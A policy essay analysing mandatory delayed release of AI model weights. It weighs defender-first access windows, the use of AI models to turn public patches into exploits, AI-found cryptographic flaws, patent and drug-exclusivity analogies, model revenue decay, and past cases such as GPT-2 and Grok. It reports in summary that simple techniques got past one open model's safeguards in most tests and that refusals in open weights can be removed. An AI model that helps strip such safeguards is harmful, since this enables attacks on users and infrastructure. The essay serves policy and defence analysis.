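The customary limit on keeping a software flaw secret is 90 days, which Google's Project Zero popularized. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports security researcher Himanshu Anand's view that the assumptions behind this limit no longer hold, including the assumption that whoever finds a flaw is probably the only one who has. When many people run similar models over the same code, secrecy protects users for less time.

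### Whom does withholding delay?

Daniel Commey, who wrote *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, compares four policies for a model that could serve both attackers and defenders:

- **Controlled access:** outsiders use the model only through the developer's service or another restricted arrangement.
- **Defender-first window:** selected defenders get the model at once, and the public gets the weights later.
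- **Safeguarded open weights:** the developer publishes immediately, with refusals and other safeguards that users can remove.
- **Minimally restricted open weights:** the developer publishes immediately with few safeguards.

Mandatory delayed release resembles the defender-first window only if the law also gives defenders early access. Otherwise it's a period of controlled access followed by publication.

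The model has three groups of actors. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organized criminals, can steal the weights or find a substitute. Opportunistic adversaries use whatever is easy to get. The defenders are the many organizations and volunteers who maintain software and protect systems.

While the model is closed, sophisticated adversaries and defenders both look for a substitute. Commey assumes that each group finds one at a constant rate, λ, so that its average wait is 1/λ years. In his baseline, the rate is 0.95 for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which gives average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. If future years count for less at a discount rate ρ, a group's expected time with the capability is

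A = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ)).

A group that finds substitutes faster (higher λ) has the capability for longer (higher A). With Commey's ρ of 0.35, adversaries have it for 2.09 discounted years and defenders for 1.90. Restricting the model therefore favors sophisticated adversaries whenever they find substitutes faster than defenders do.

The developer may still be right not to publish. Opportunistic attackers have almost no substitutes, so publication gives them nearly the whole capability at once. Defenders may also find substitutes faster than adversaries do. In one of Commey's examples, adversaries find them at a rate of 0.2 a year and defenders at 1.5. After a year, immediate release has added about 3.7 times as much expected capability for adversaries as for defenders, because most defenders would have found a substitute without the release.

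### The chance that defenders finish first

The chance that selected defenders deploy their protections before adversaries find a substitute, and before the weights come out, depends on three quantities:

- μ is the rate at which selected defenders finish deploying, so they take 1/μ years on average.
- λ is the rate at which sophisticated adversaries find a substitute.
- τ is the length of the window in years.

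The chance that defenders finish during a very short interval d*t* at time *t* is μe^(−μt) d*t*. The chance that adversaries still have no substitute at that time is e^(−λt). If the two are independent, we can multiply them and add up the results over the whole window:

P = ∫₀^τ μe^(−μt) e^(−λt) dt = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

The fraction μ/(μ + λ) is the chance that defenders would win a race with no deadline. The part in brackets is the chance that somebody wins before the weights come out.

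Commey's baseline for μ is 2.5, so defenders take almost five months on average. The table compares his baseline for adversaries with a rate of 3. A rate of 3 means an average wait of four months, which is about the lag that Epoch AI measured for open models.

| Length of window | P when λ = 0.95 | P when λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| 6 months | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| 12 months | 0.70 | 0.45 |
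| 24 months | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| No limit | 0.72 | 0.45 |

When adversaries need four months on average, lengthening the window from one year to two raises the defenders' chance of success by only 0.002. If defenders worked twice as fast, their chance would rise from 0.45 to 0.62 in a one-year window, and would still be 0.61 in a six-month window. A government that wants to protect people should therefore fund testing and installing fixes before it argues for a second year of delay.

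The assumption of a constant rate is crude, because an attacker who relies on open models gets nothing until someone publishes a good enough one, and then gets it immediately. If that happened exactly four months after launch, defenders would have a 0.57 chance of finishing first, and any time in the window after the fourth month would add nothing. The formula also leaves out protections that don't work and leaks from the selected defenders, both of which would make the window less useful.

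The developer also has little commercial reason to hurry. Commey notes that controlled access protects a company's subscription income whether or not it makes anyone safer. A law that granted exclusivity without requiring anything in return would reward the developer financially for waiting.

### Which policy comes out best?

Commey then estimates each policy's net effect on society by adding the benefits of access and subtracting the expected harm and a one-time penalty for irreversible losses. The harm depends on how far adversaries are ahead of defenders and how much opportunistic misuse there is. He compares the policies using his baseline inputs, then repeats the comparison for 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs.

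| Policy | Baseline score (higher is better) | Share of combinations in which it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Defender-first window | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Safeguarded open weights | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | −1.955 | 6.8% |

These results are weak evidence for any particular law. Commey chose the inputs to illustrate the argument and didn't estimate them from data. The best window in the baseline lasts 1.72 years, but he capped the window at two years and warns against reading the result as a recommendation. The percentages show how much of the chosen range of inputs favors each policy, not the probability that the policy is best. They also depend on that range, and when he widens it, controlled access is best in 32.3% of combinations and safeguarded open weights in 33.4%.

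The model is more useful for showing which assumptions affect whether controlled access is the best option. When opportunistic misuse is in the lowest quarter of its range, controlled access is best in only 2.5% of combinations, compared with 38.2% in the highest quarter. Controlled access also does worse when adversaries find substitutes quickly. So the case for delayed release depends heavily on how many people would do harm only if they could freely download the weights, which nobody has measured.

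Commey also assumes that the public benefits most from open weights, less from a window, and least from controlled access. He varies the size of the differences but never the order. Someone who doubts that openness brings large benefits has less reason to rely on the rankings.

### Early access to Mythos Preview

The best real test so far began in April 2026, when Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders through a program called Project Glasswing. Mozilla used it to look for flaws in its Firefox browser and fixed 271 in a single release. According to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, Mozilla hadn't seen any that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. But no human team could have found so many so quickly.

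Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* concludes that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". (A zero-day is a flaw that attackers can use before a fix exists.) Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agrees, provided defenders can write patches and get them to users quickly.

Mozilla has a security team and can send updates to its users, but many software projects depend on a few volunteers. According to Aspen Digital, a technology policy program, Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. By May 22 it had found 23,019 possible flaws, and reviewers had confirmed 1,587 as real and serious. Anthropic had told maintainers about an estimated 530 of these, and the maintainers had fixed 75. Several asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they couldn't keep up.

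These figures allow a rough estimate of μ. Maintainers fixed just under 5% of the confirmed flaws in the six or seven weeks after Anthropic announced the model. At that pace, μ would be about 0.4 rather than 2.5, and defenders would have only a 0.11 chance of finishing first in a one-year window when λ is 3. The pace may have picked up after May, since the program was new, but the number of flaws was also growing. The Decoder's *Security vulnerability reports have exploded since AI models started hunting for bugs* cites Epoch AI data showing that 21 organizations reported about 1,500 serious flaws in June, more than 3.5 times the previous monthly record.

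Aspen Digital also reports that the median time to fully fix a flaw that the US government lists as already under attack has risen from 32 days to 43. On average, attackers now exploit a newly disclosed flaw in less than a day.

The head start was short, because Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in August. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that this model could also build complete exploits on its own. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but they acknowledge that the model can help defenders. They say Glasswing's members had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software by then.

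If a release law had counted the delay from the start of Glasswing, a twelve-month rule would require Anthropic to publish Mythos Preview's weights in April 2027, long after GLM-5.3. A three-month rule would have required it in July 2026, before GLM-5.3. That would have given the public a stronger model sooner, but while maintainers were still struggling to fix the backlog of flaws.

Early access also leaves out most of the people who need protection. A water company may never hear about the program, and if it got the model, it might not know which reported flaws were real. Aspen Digital therefore wants the US government to give critical infrastructure operators training and help checking results, as well as tools. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that collects reports of flaws, checks them and passes them on in order of importance. *Who Does Withholding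 Delay?* points out that the announcement gave no figures on how quickly anyone fixes the flaws.

### When a fix helps attackers

Attackers can use a fix to find the flaw it corrects. Firefox's code is public, so anyone can read a fix before Mozilla sends it to users. Security researchers call this interval the patch gap. Exploiting a flaw during that gap used to take skill and patience. Anthropic cites a 2020 analysis of 25 flaws, 16 of which took attackers a month or more to exploit after disclosure. The AI model Mythos Preview autonomously built eight working exploits from 18 recent Firefox patches.

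Attackers can now use a free model to exploit flaws that public security fixes reveal. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 compromised all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26, using only information that was public when each version came out. An attacker could have stolen files and saved passwords from someone who just visited a malicious web page. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing and took 12 to 48 hours.

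The $1,000 figure excludes startup costs. The Epoch AI researchers spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including building a realistic test environment. They also spent around $100,000 trying to compromise Google's Chrome browser and failed. They reported a previously unknown flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in the October 27 release. They make no claim about whether open models help attackers more than defenders overall.

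The Firefox results still show that the number of fixes is an imperfect measure of protection. A defender-first window produces many fixes in a short time, and until people install them, each one may guide attackers to a flaw they hadn't known about. Customers who update slowly could be worse off for a while as a result. Ament and colleagues advise software makers to keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, and then to ship them faster. Firefox and Chrome now update every week, but the attacks in the experiment took less time than that.

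A single delay can help defenders fix the flaws that exist when the model launches, but it can't close the patch gap, which reopens with every new fix. Software makers would have to update faster permanently to close it. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) reports that experts expect attackers to benefit from automation two to three years before defenders do. If they're right, a twelve-month exclusive period would end while attackers still had the advantage.

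Some systems will never be patched, however long the delay. Schneier notes in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* that a lot of older software, including the software in internet-connected devices, has no security team and sometimes can't be patched at all. Extra months help protect these systems only if their owners replace or disconnect the devices.

### When replacement takes years

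Defenders can find a flaw in encryption long before they can repair it. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that, while testing unreleased models, each had discovered mathematical flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that the internet relies on. An ordinary patch can't remove such flaws. The companies told the US government first and are withholding their methods. They say there is no immediate threat to the public.

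Organizations can protect themselves by moving to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different mathematics and is designed to withstand quantum computers. Each organization has to find every place where it uses the old methods and replace them without breaking anything. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the US government had already moved its deadline for this from 2035 to 2030, and that Google aims for 2029. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to take several years and now plan to finish in the first half of 2027.

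If a company launched a model with these abilities in January 2027 under a twelve-month rule, it would have to publish the weights in January 2028, at least a year before Google's target and two years before the government's. In the formula, an organization that needs three years on average has a μ of 0.33. Even with the slower adversaries in the table, its chance of finishing first in a one-year window is only 0.19. An executive at a security company told Otto that the change would be hardest for critical infrastructure and others short of money and staff, which means many organizations would be further behind than the average.

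Replacing the encryption doesn't protect everything, either. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports the National Security Agency's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages, which they could read later if they learned to break the encryption. A delay protects those messages only if the secrets in them go out of date before then. The agency also warns that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later.

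The new methods might also need replacing. In the same week, Anthropic released separate research that weakens the mathematics behind two of the post-quantum standards. Otto reports that the company found no practical way to break the standards but is somewhat less confident in their long-term security. Officials therefore want organizations to build systems whose encryption is easy to change. That preparation would help whichever method failed next, and organizations can start it before anyone announces a dangerous model.

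Keeping the models closed gives defenders some of the time they need, though nobody knows how much. Anthropic and OpenAI point out that other laboratories may make the same discoveries. For now, the two companies can restrict access to their findings and strengthen the safeguards that stop their models from helping with new attacks on encryption. If a law made them publish the weights before the vulnerable encryption had been replaced, anyone with enough hardware could remove those safeguards and use the models to look for the same weaknesses.

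## What do patents and drug data exclusivity teach about the length of exclusivity?

Patents and drug exclusivity last for many years because machines and medicines can earn money for many years. A frontier AI model probably earns most of its revenue within a year of launch, so a twelve-month exclusive period would protect most of that revenue, while a six-month period would put much more of it at risk. Neither system is a good guide to how long release should be delayed for safety, because a medicine doesn't become more dangerous when its protection ends.

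### The patent bargain

A patent lets an inventor stop anyone else from making, using or selling an invention for a limited time. In return, the inventor publishes a description of how it works, which others can study from the start to look for improvements. In the United States, a new patent lasts 20 years from the application date, according to FDA's *Frequently Asked Questions on Patents and Exclusivity*, a guide from the US drug regulator.

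A patent's twenty-year term starts at the application, so products that are slow to reach the market get less protection. Budish, Roin and Williams (2016) point out in *Patents and Research Investments* that drug companies almost always apply for a patent before they start clinical trials. If trials and approval take eight years, only twelve years of the patent remain when sales begin, not counting any extension.

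A release law could create the same problem for safety testing. Suppose developers must release a model's weights twelve months after they finish training it. A developer that tests its model for six months before launch can sell it exclusively for six months, while a careless competitor that launches immediately gets twelve. Counting the twelve months from launch would remove this penalty, and a final deadline, such as 18 months after training ends, would discourage long private use before launch.

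### Drug data exclusivity

A company must run clinical trials to show the regulator that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it. A generic manufacturer can skip most of these trials by showing that its product is equivalent and relying on the original company's trial data. Data exclusivity prevents generic manufacturers from relying on that data for a fixed time. It normally starts when the regulator approves the original medicine, and it runs separately from any patent.

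The Congressional Research Service's *Drug Pricing and the Law* (2019) lists the US exclusivity periods. A drug with a new active ingredient gets five years, and a biologic (a medicine made from living cells or other biological material) gets twelve. The maker of a biosimilar, roughly a generic version of a biologic, can't apply for approval during the first four of those twelve years.

The European Union has just changed its exclusivity terms for medicines. EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026) reports that the new law enters into force on December 23, 2026, and most of it will apply from December 2028. Baker McKenzie's *EU Pharma Package* (2025) writes the old formula as 8+2(+1): eight years of data protection, two years of market protection and a possible extra year. During market protection, generic manufacturers can use the data to prepare their products but can't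 sell them. The reform cuts basic market protection to one year and allows more extensions. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU medicine rules promise access boost but raise industry tensions* (2026), the total can reach 11 years, or 12 if the company uses a special voucher.

| Medicine | Length of exclusivity |
|---|---|
| US, drug with a new active ingredient | 5 years |
| US, biologic | 12 years |
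| EU, new medicine under the old rules | 10 years, or 11 with an extension |
| EU, new medicine under the new rules | 9 years, up to 11 with extensions, or 12 with a voucher |

Politics as well as economics shaped these numbers. The European Commission first proposed six years of data protection, according to Health Policy Watch's *EU clinches pharma reform*. The drug industry lobbied for more, and legislators kept the existing eight years.

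The exclusive period in a release law resembles data exclusivity more than a patent, because both leave competitors free to do the work themselves. A competitor could run its own trials of the same drug, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the expense usually makes this impractical, so data exclusivity may keep competitors out about as well as a ban on selling the drug. AI companies, by contrast, repeat each other's work within months. A twelve-month exclusive period would therefore protect a developer from free copies of its own model, but not from equally good free models released by others.

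### Nordhaus's trade-off

The economist William Nordhaus set out the standard theory of patent length in 1969. Budish and colleagues give a simplified version, in which a company pursues a research project only if

p × min(t, T) × π ≥ c.

Here *c* is the cost of the research, *p* is the chance that it succeeds, and π is the yearly profit while the company has exclusivity. The legal term is *t* years, the invention becomes obsolete after *T* years, and min(t, T) is the shorter of the two. A longer legal term makes more projects worth pursuing if the inventions stay useful that long.

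Exclusivity also has a cost, because a company without competitors charges more and some people go without the product. Suppose an invention is worth v₁ a year to society under monopoly and a larger amount, v₂, under competition. Its expected net value over its whole life is

W = p × [min(t, T) × v₁ + (T − min(t, T)) × v₂] − c.

Each extra year of exclusivity replaces a year worth v₂ with a year worth only v₁. The formulas omit discounting because Budish and colleagues assume the yearly amounts grow at the discount rate.

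Suppose a project costs $100 million, has a 50% chance of success and would earn $40 million a year for ten years if it succeeds. The company needs five years of exclusivity to break even. The invention is worth $50 million a year to society under monopoly and $60 million under competition. With a four-year term, society gets nothing because the company doesn't invest. A five-year term produces a net value of $175 million, and a ten-year term produces $150 million. The best term for this invention is the shortest one that gets the company to invest.

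A patent law has to set one term for many inventions. Every project in this table has a 50% chance of success and a yearly profit of $40 million.

| Project | Cost | Useful life | Exclusivity needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | $10 million | 3 years | 6 months |
| Machine | $100 million | 10 years | 5 years |
| Medicine | $300 million | 20 years | 15 years |

A five-year term is right for the machine but too short for the medicine, so nobody develops the medicine. It covers the software's whole useful life, although six months of exclusivity would have been enough. Lengthening the term to 20 years would get the medicine developed, but it would also delay competition for the machine until the machine was obsolete. It would make no difference to the software.

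### How much does a longer term increase research?

To choose a term, a legislator needs to know how much extra research a longer term would produce. Nearly fifty years after Nordhaus published his theory, Budish and colleagues concluded there was "essentially no credible empirical evidence" on this. Stronger patent rights in Japan in 1988 didn't measurably increase Japanese companies' research. Studies of drug patent laws in 26 countries and of major patent reforms in 60 countries over 150 years also found no measurable increase in domestic research.

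One study did find a large response: patent applications rose 21% after a 114-day extension. But companies may only have changed when they applied. Budish and colleagues' own work on cancer trials implies that an extra year of protection increases research investment by 7% to 24%. That estimate assumes that shorter trials encourage research only by leaving more time on the patent, which they call a very strong assumption.

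The studies that found no effect aren't very reassuring about a release law. Companies sell inventions around the world, so a change in one country's patent law may hardly affect their total reward. A company that loses a patent in Japan can still have one in the United States, but if one country forces a developer to publish its weights, the developer loses exclusivity everywhere.

A term can also be so short that it harms the public by delaying access. *A Minimum Optimal Patent Term* drops Nordhaus's assumption that innovation happens at a fixed time and finds that, below a certain length, a longer patent brings both earlier invention and earlier expiry. Suppose a developer would launch a model in January 2028 under a twelve-month rule but wait until January 2029 under a six-month rule because it needed longer to raise the money. The public would get the weights in January 2029 under the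 twelve-month rule and in July 2029 under the six-month rule. Competition makes such a long delay unlikely for a leading AI company today, but it could happen to a smaller one.

Companies can also profit from being first without any legal protection. In the simulations in Scherer's *First Mover Advantages and Optimal Patent Protection* (2014), a head start, experience that lowers costs, and a good reputation usually made research worthwhile. The exceptions were mostly small markets and markets where imitators took customers quickly. The market for frontier models is enormous, but competitors imitate them very quickly, so these results don't clearly favor a short or a long exclusive period.

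### How long does a model earn money?

The best data on models' commercial lives come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many companies' models and can easily switch between them. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) tracked 62 frontier versions there. After a four-week adoption period, the median version lost half its share of the marketplace's revenue within twelve weeks and 96% within a year. Model developers typically announced a version's retirement after eleven months and stopped running it after sixteen.

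Other companies' newer models took about four fifths of the lost share. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had more than 80% of paid revenue on OpenRouter in early 2025, then lost three quarters of that share within four weeks of its successor's launch. Competitors released comparable models in the same weeks. *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) found similar turnover in another usage dataset, where DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models dominated early in the year and then gave way to newer ones.

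Zhang and colleagues estimate that the price of a given level of ability falls by 71% a year. Developers rarely change the listed price of an existing model, but customers leave it for newer models that do more for the money. Open models compete at even lower prices. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis estimate in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that they are about 90% cheaper than comparable closed models.

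The decline also varies widely by use. On OpenRouter, a frontier model's share of programming work halves in nine weeks and its share of role-play in seven months, while its share of translation doesn't fall at all. Large companies with negotiated contracts don't appear in the data, and they probably switch more slowly because they have tested their systems with a particular model. A single model's exclusive period could therefore end long after most programmers had left but while translators were still paying for it.

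### What share of revenue would come before release?

A model can lose most of its market share and still earn as much as before, because the market is growing so fast. OpenRouter's total revenue grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier version's first year. The median version still on sale after a year was earning only 8% less than at the start. But OpenRouter grew faster than the largest AI developers did. When Zhang and colleagues used those developers' growth instead, they estimated that revenue fell by 67% to 78%.

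We can use these figures to estimate how much of a model's lifetime revenue a developer would earn before having to publish. The example assumes that the model starts at full revenue on launch day, that its revenue changes at a steady rate, and that the developer stops selling it after 16 months. If revenue declines at a continuous yearly rate *d*, the exclusive period is *D* years and the model is on sale for *L* years, the share earned before release is

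(1 − e^(−dD)) / (1 − e^(−dL)), for any *D* up to *L*.

| Assumption about revenue | Earned in 6 months | Earned in 12 months | Earned in 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays level, roughly as on OpenRouter | 38% | 75% | 100% |
| Falls 72% a year, as it might for a large developer | 58% | 88% | 100% |
| Falls 96% a year, as it would if the market didn't grow | 81% | 97% | 100% |

The middle row is probably the most realistic for a leading developer. On that assumption, a twelve-month rule would put 12% of the model's revenue at risk, and a six-month rule 42%. A 24-month rule would put none of the model's own revenue at risk, because the model would have left the market eight months earlier.

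The results depend heavily on how long the model stays on sale. If a model brought in steady revenue for three years, the developer would have earned only a third of it after twelve months. A model could sell for that long if progress slowed or if one company got so far ahead that nobody could replace its model.

### Would developers invest less?

Even without a release law, a model may not keep its lead long enough to pay for itself. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimates that OpenAI made about $6 billion in revenue during the four months when GPT-5 was its main model, and had about $2 billion left after the cost of running its models. OpenAI had spent around $5 billion on research and development in the four months before GPT-5's launch.

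In Nordhaus's terms, *T* was four months. At the same rate of profit, OpenAI would have needed about ten months to recover the $5 billion. No legal exclusive period could have given it that long, because competitors' models and its own successor arrived first. A twelve-month rule wouldn't have forced OpenAI to publish GPT-5's weights until long after GPT-5.2 had replaced it.

But these figures cover everything OpenAI sold, including the older GPT-4o. A twelve-month rule would have made GPT-4o's weights public in May 2025, before GPT-5 launched. Sevilla and colleagues also had to choose somewhat arbitrarily which research costs to count, and they note that research on GPT-5 probably helped with later models. So their numbers are better evidence that models become obsolete quickly than of what a release law would have cost OpenAI.

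The revenue table leaves out customers that a published old model could take from the developer's newer one. Zhang and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of this effect. Suppose a year-old model gets 4% as much use as a new one at the same price, in line with the 96% loss of share. In the OpenRouter data, a model that costs 90% less gets about 4.9 times as much use, other things being equal. A published year-old model at a tenth of the new model's price would then get about a fifth as much use. It would get nearly half as much if customers' response to price were at the top of the estimated range. Zhang and colleagues warn that they may have underestimated this response.

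This would be a serious loss for a developer whose customers had no other cheap option. But customers can already choose open models that are only months behind, so one more would probably take far less business. Both the cost to developers and the benefit to the public therefore depend on whether comparable open models already exist.

Investors also pay for the chance that a company will eventually gain a lasting lead over its competitors. Sevilla and colleagues point out that losses today can make sense if investors expect large profits later, for instance because one company finds a secret method or gets more computing power. A permanent release law would make the chance of such a lead less valuable, even if it cost the company little on its current models. Supporters of the law may welcome this, since they worry about a company with that kind of lead, but it would probably make raising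 money harder.

People disagree about whether lower investment would be bad. Zhang and colleagues calculate that, with companies' strategies held fixed, companies invest too little in better models, because customers gain more from an improvement than competitors lose. Their calculation includes profits, customers' gains and computing costs, but not misuse. Someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast for society to adapt could see lower investment as an advantage.

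### Do old weights expose methods that new models use?

A developer might object that even a late release would reveal methods its newer models still depend on. The OpenRouter study supports part of this objection. Zhang and colleagues separately estimate how fast a particular version loses value and how fast the underlying capability that the developer carries over into its next models loses value.

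| Time since launch | Value left in the version | Value left in the carried-over capability |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | about 4% | 50% to 61% |
| 24 months | about 0.2% | 25% to 37% |

After a year the old model is worth very little, but what the developer learned keeps at least half its value. If publishing the weights gave competitors all that knowledge, a twelve-month delay would protect only the smaller part of the investment.

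Published weights reveal only some of how a company built its model. They show the model's design and make distillation easier, but they don't contain the training data in usable form, the practice problems used in reinforcement learning, or a record of what the company tried and abandoned. Competitors learn some of these things anyway by hiring the company's staff.

The objection is much stronger against a law that also requires training scripts or equivalent documentation, as Upadhyay and colleagues propose for small research models. For a frontier model, this requirement would reveal much more of what the developer's next model depends on, and the government might have to compensate developers for their trade secrets. A legislator who mainly wants to let people run older models could leave it out.

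Developers could also change what they invest in. A company that knows its weights will become public has a reason to put its best ideas into things the weights don't contain, such as training data, software that coordinates several models, or stored information about each customer. It might spend just as much, but the published model would be less useful without the rest of the product.

### Renewing protection with minor changes

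Drug companies have several ways to keep their profits after the basic term ends. One is evergreening, in which a company makes a modest change to an existing medicine and gets new protection for the changed version. US law encourages some of this, because a company that runs new clinical trials to support a change, such as a new use for the drug, can get three years of exclusivity. *FDA Guidance Sheds (Some) New Light on 3-Year New Clinical Investigation Exclusivity* (Koblitz, Karst and Wicks, 2026) describes this as an incentive to develop follow-on products.

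An AI developer could do the equivalent by updating a model slightly, calling it new, and claiming a new exclusive period. Developers update often enough for this to work. Zhang and colleagues found that each of four companies released between seven and nineteen successors while its leading model was on the market. If every update restarted a twelve-month exclusive period for the whole product line, a developer that released one every few months would never have to publish any weights.

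US law on biologics has a stricter rule. According to the Congressional Research Service, a company doesn't get another twelve years of exclusivity for a new dose, a new use or a new way of giving the medicine. A change to the product's structure doesn't qualify either, unless it changes the product's safety, purity or potency. Alston & Bird (2026), a law firm, says that a supplement to an existing license doesn't qualify.

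A release law could borrow this test and give a new exclusive period only to a model that was substantially more capable than the last one. But benchmark scores often can't show which of two models is more capable, so the developer and the regulator could argue for months over whether an update qualified.

Giving every version its own exclusivity period, starting on the day customers could first use it, would be simpler. An update would then have a later release date but couldn't postpone the original's, and nobody would have to decide whether the update was important. The developer would have to keep a copy of each version, and the regulator would have more releases to check, but two nearly identical versions would rarely need fully separate safety reviews.

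### Paying competitors and moving customers

A generic manufacturer sometimes challenges a patent in court, and the patent's owner may pay it to drop the case and stay out of the market for a few years. Both companies can gain because they share the monopoly profits that competition would have eliminated, while patients and insurers pay higher prices. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that such payments can violate antitrust law.

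A release law would require a developer to publish its weights, so the developer couldn't avoid that duty by paying a competitor. But it could give the large cloud companies a share of its revenue in return for not hosting the old model. The weights would then be public, but most people couldn't use them. The developer could also pay an open-weight company to keep a competing model closed. Competition authorities would need to watch for both kinds of deal.

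Drug companies also move patients to a new version before generic copies of the old one arrive. In 2014 the maker of Namenda, an Alzheimer's drug, planned to withdraw its twice-daily tablets and switch patients to a once-daily capsule with longer patent protection. Patients who had already switched were unlikely to switch back when cheap generic tablets appeared. US courts ordered the company to keep selling the tablets until generics were available.

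AI developers already do something similar for ordinary business reasons. They make the new model the default in their apps, then retire the old one. The median model is retired at 16 months, so a 12-month rule would usually make the weights public about four months before the service ended, and customers could move the old model to another host without interruption. Under an 18-month rule, the typical model would be retired two months before its weights were released. Most customers would have rebuilt their systems around its successor by then, so the release would do little for them.

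The law could require developers to keep a model available until they publish its weights. This would help a hospital that wants to stay with a version it has tested, but it would take up chips that the developer could use for newer models. The requirement also couldn't stop people from moving to a better model because they prefer it. They may have more reason to switch than patients do, since a new AI model is often much better than the last, while a new capsule may be hardly better than the old tablet.

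### Preparing for the end of exclusivity

Drug law also lets competitors prepare before protection ends. The EU's Bolar exemption allows generic manufacturers to carry out studies and seek approval in advance. The Council of the EU's *‘Pharma package’: Council and Parliament reach a deal on new rules* (2025) explains that the aim is to have generics available on the first day after the intellectual property rights expire. The US rule on biosimilars similarly leaves eight years between the first possible application and the first possible approval.

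A release law could require developers to give hosts technical details, such as memory requirements, a few months before a model's release. Customers could then use the model sooner after release, which matters more for a product that becomes outdated in months rather than decades. Hosts wouldn't need the weights before release, so the requirement would add little risk of a leak.

Governments also use extra exclusivity as a reward. Under the new EU rules, a company that develops a priority antibiotic gets a voucher for one more year of market protection, which it can use on a different product. It can't use the voucher on a medicine with yearly sales above €490 million, because the delay to generics would cost health systems too much.

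A legislator could likewise offer AI developers a few extra months of exclusivity for work that benefits everyone, such as helping maintainers fix the software flaws that a model finds. This would reward developers for using the delay well. But the richest companies would find it easiest to earn the extension, and they would want it most for their most powerful models. The law would need to exclude those models, with a limit like the one on the EU voucher. Otherwise, the extension would increase the concentration of power that the law is supposed to reduce.

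### Where the comparison breaks down

When a drug's protection ends, the public still has other safeguards. Regulators know who makes each generic and must approve it before it is sold, and the manufacturer can recall a contaminated batch. Most medicines also treat only one disease or a few related ones, so their risks are fairly easy to list. By contrast, anyone can download a model's released weights without approval, the developer can't recall them, and the same model can help with homework, hacking and biology.

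Nordhaus's formula leaves out the main reason to delay publication, which is to prevent misuse. In the formula, the end of exclusivity is purely good for the public, so the best term is the shortest one that keeps companies investing. With a dangerous model, each extra month of exclusivity may also prevent some harm. A legislator could reasonably use the evidence on revenue to set a minimum of about a year, but would need separate evidence about misuse to justify a longer term.

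Patents also differ from delayed release in when knowledge becomes public. A patent makes an invention public early but restricts its use, so other inventors can learn from it for the whole term. A release law lets the developer keep the weights secret until the exclusivity period ends, so outside researchers can't study them while the model is most important. Keeping the weights secret at first is still safer for a dangerous model, because someone planning an attack wouldn't obey a legal restriction on using published weights.

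An inventor who applies for a patent chooses to disclose the invention in exchange for the right to stop competitors from using it. A company that prefers secrecy can instead keep its invention as a trade secret for as long as nobody else discovers it. AI developers can already keep their weights secret, and a release law would take that option away without giving them a new right in return. They would therefore have more reason to oppose the law than drug companies have to oppose a patent system.

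Mandatory release is also harder to enforce than patent expiry. A patent expires even if the government does nothing, and other companies can then use a description that is already public. Exclusivity over model weights ends only when the developer hands over a file that nobody else has. If the developer delays, sends the wrong version or challenges the order in court, the weights stay secret in the meantime. After a few months, the model may have lost much of its remaining value to the public.

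## Where has delayed release been tried?

Several AI developers have published a model's weights after keeping them private for between eleven days and about a year. No law required any of them to publish. They kept promises that set a definite date a short time away, but xAI appears to have missed the only promise made many months ahead to publish a recent flagship model. Delayed release has a longer record in software licenses and government secrecy rules, and a set date has worked best where nobody had to do anything when it arrived.

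| Model | First announced or offered | Full weights published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | February 14, 2019 | November 5, 2019 | almost 9 months |
| Grok-1 (xAI) | November 2023 | March 17, 2024 | about 4 months |
| Grok 2 (xAI) | August 2024 | August 23, 2025 | about 12 months |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | promised for about February 2026, apparently still unpublished | over 21 months so far |
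| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 16, 2026 | July 27, 2026 | 11 days |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | August 14, 2026 | promised for late August 2026, now public | about 2 weeks |

### GPT-2

GPT-2 could continue whatever text a user typed in, often convincingly for a paragraph or more. When OpenAI announced it, they published only a version about a twelfth the size of the full model, because they feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. OpenAI set no date for publishing the full model and said it would discuss the policy again in six months.

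OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August 2019 and the full model in November. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* calls this staged release the "canonical example" of using time as a policy instrument. Between the stages, outside researchers studied how people might misuse the larger versions, and OpenAI built a detector that recognized about 95% of the full model's output. In November the company said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

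By then the full model was no longer exclusive. In August, eleven weeks before OpenAI's final release, two recent Brown University graduates had published their own copy, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

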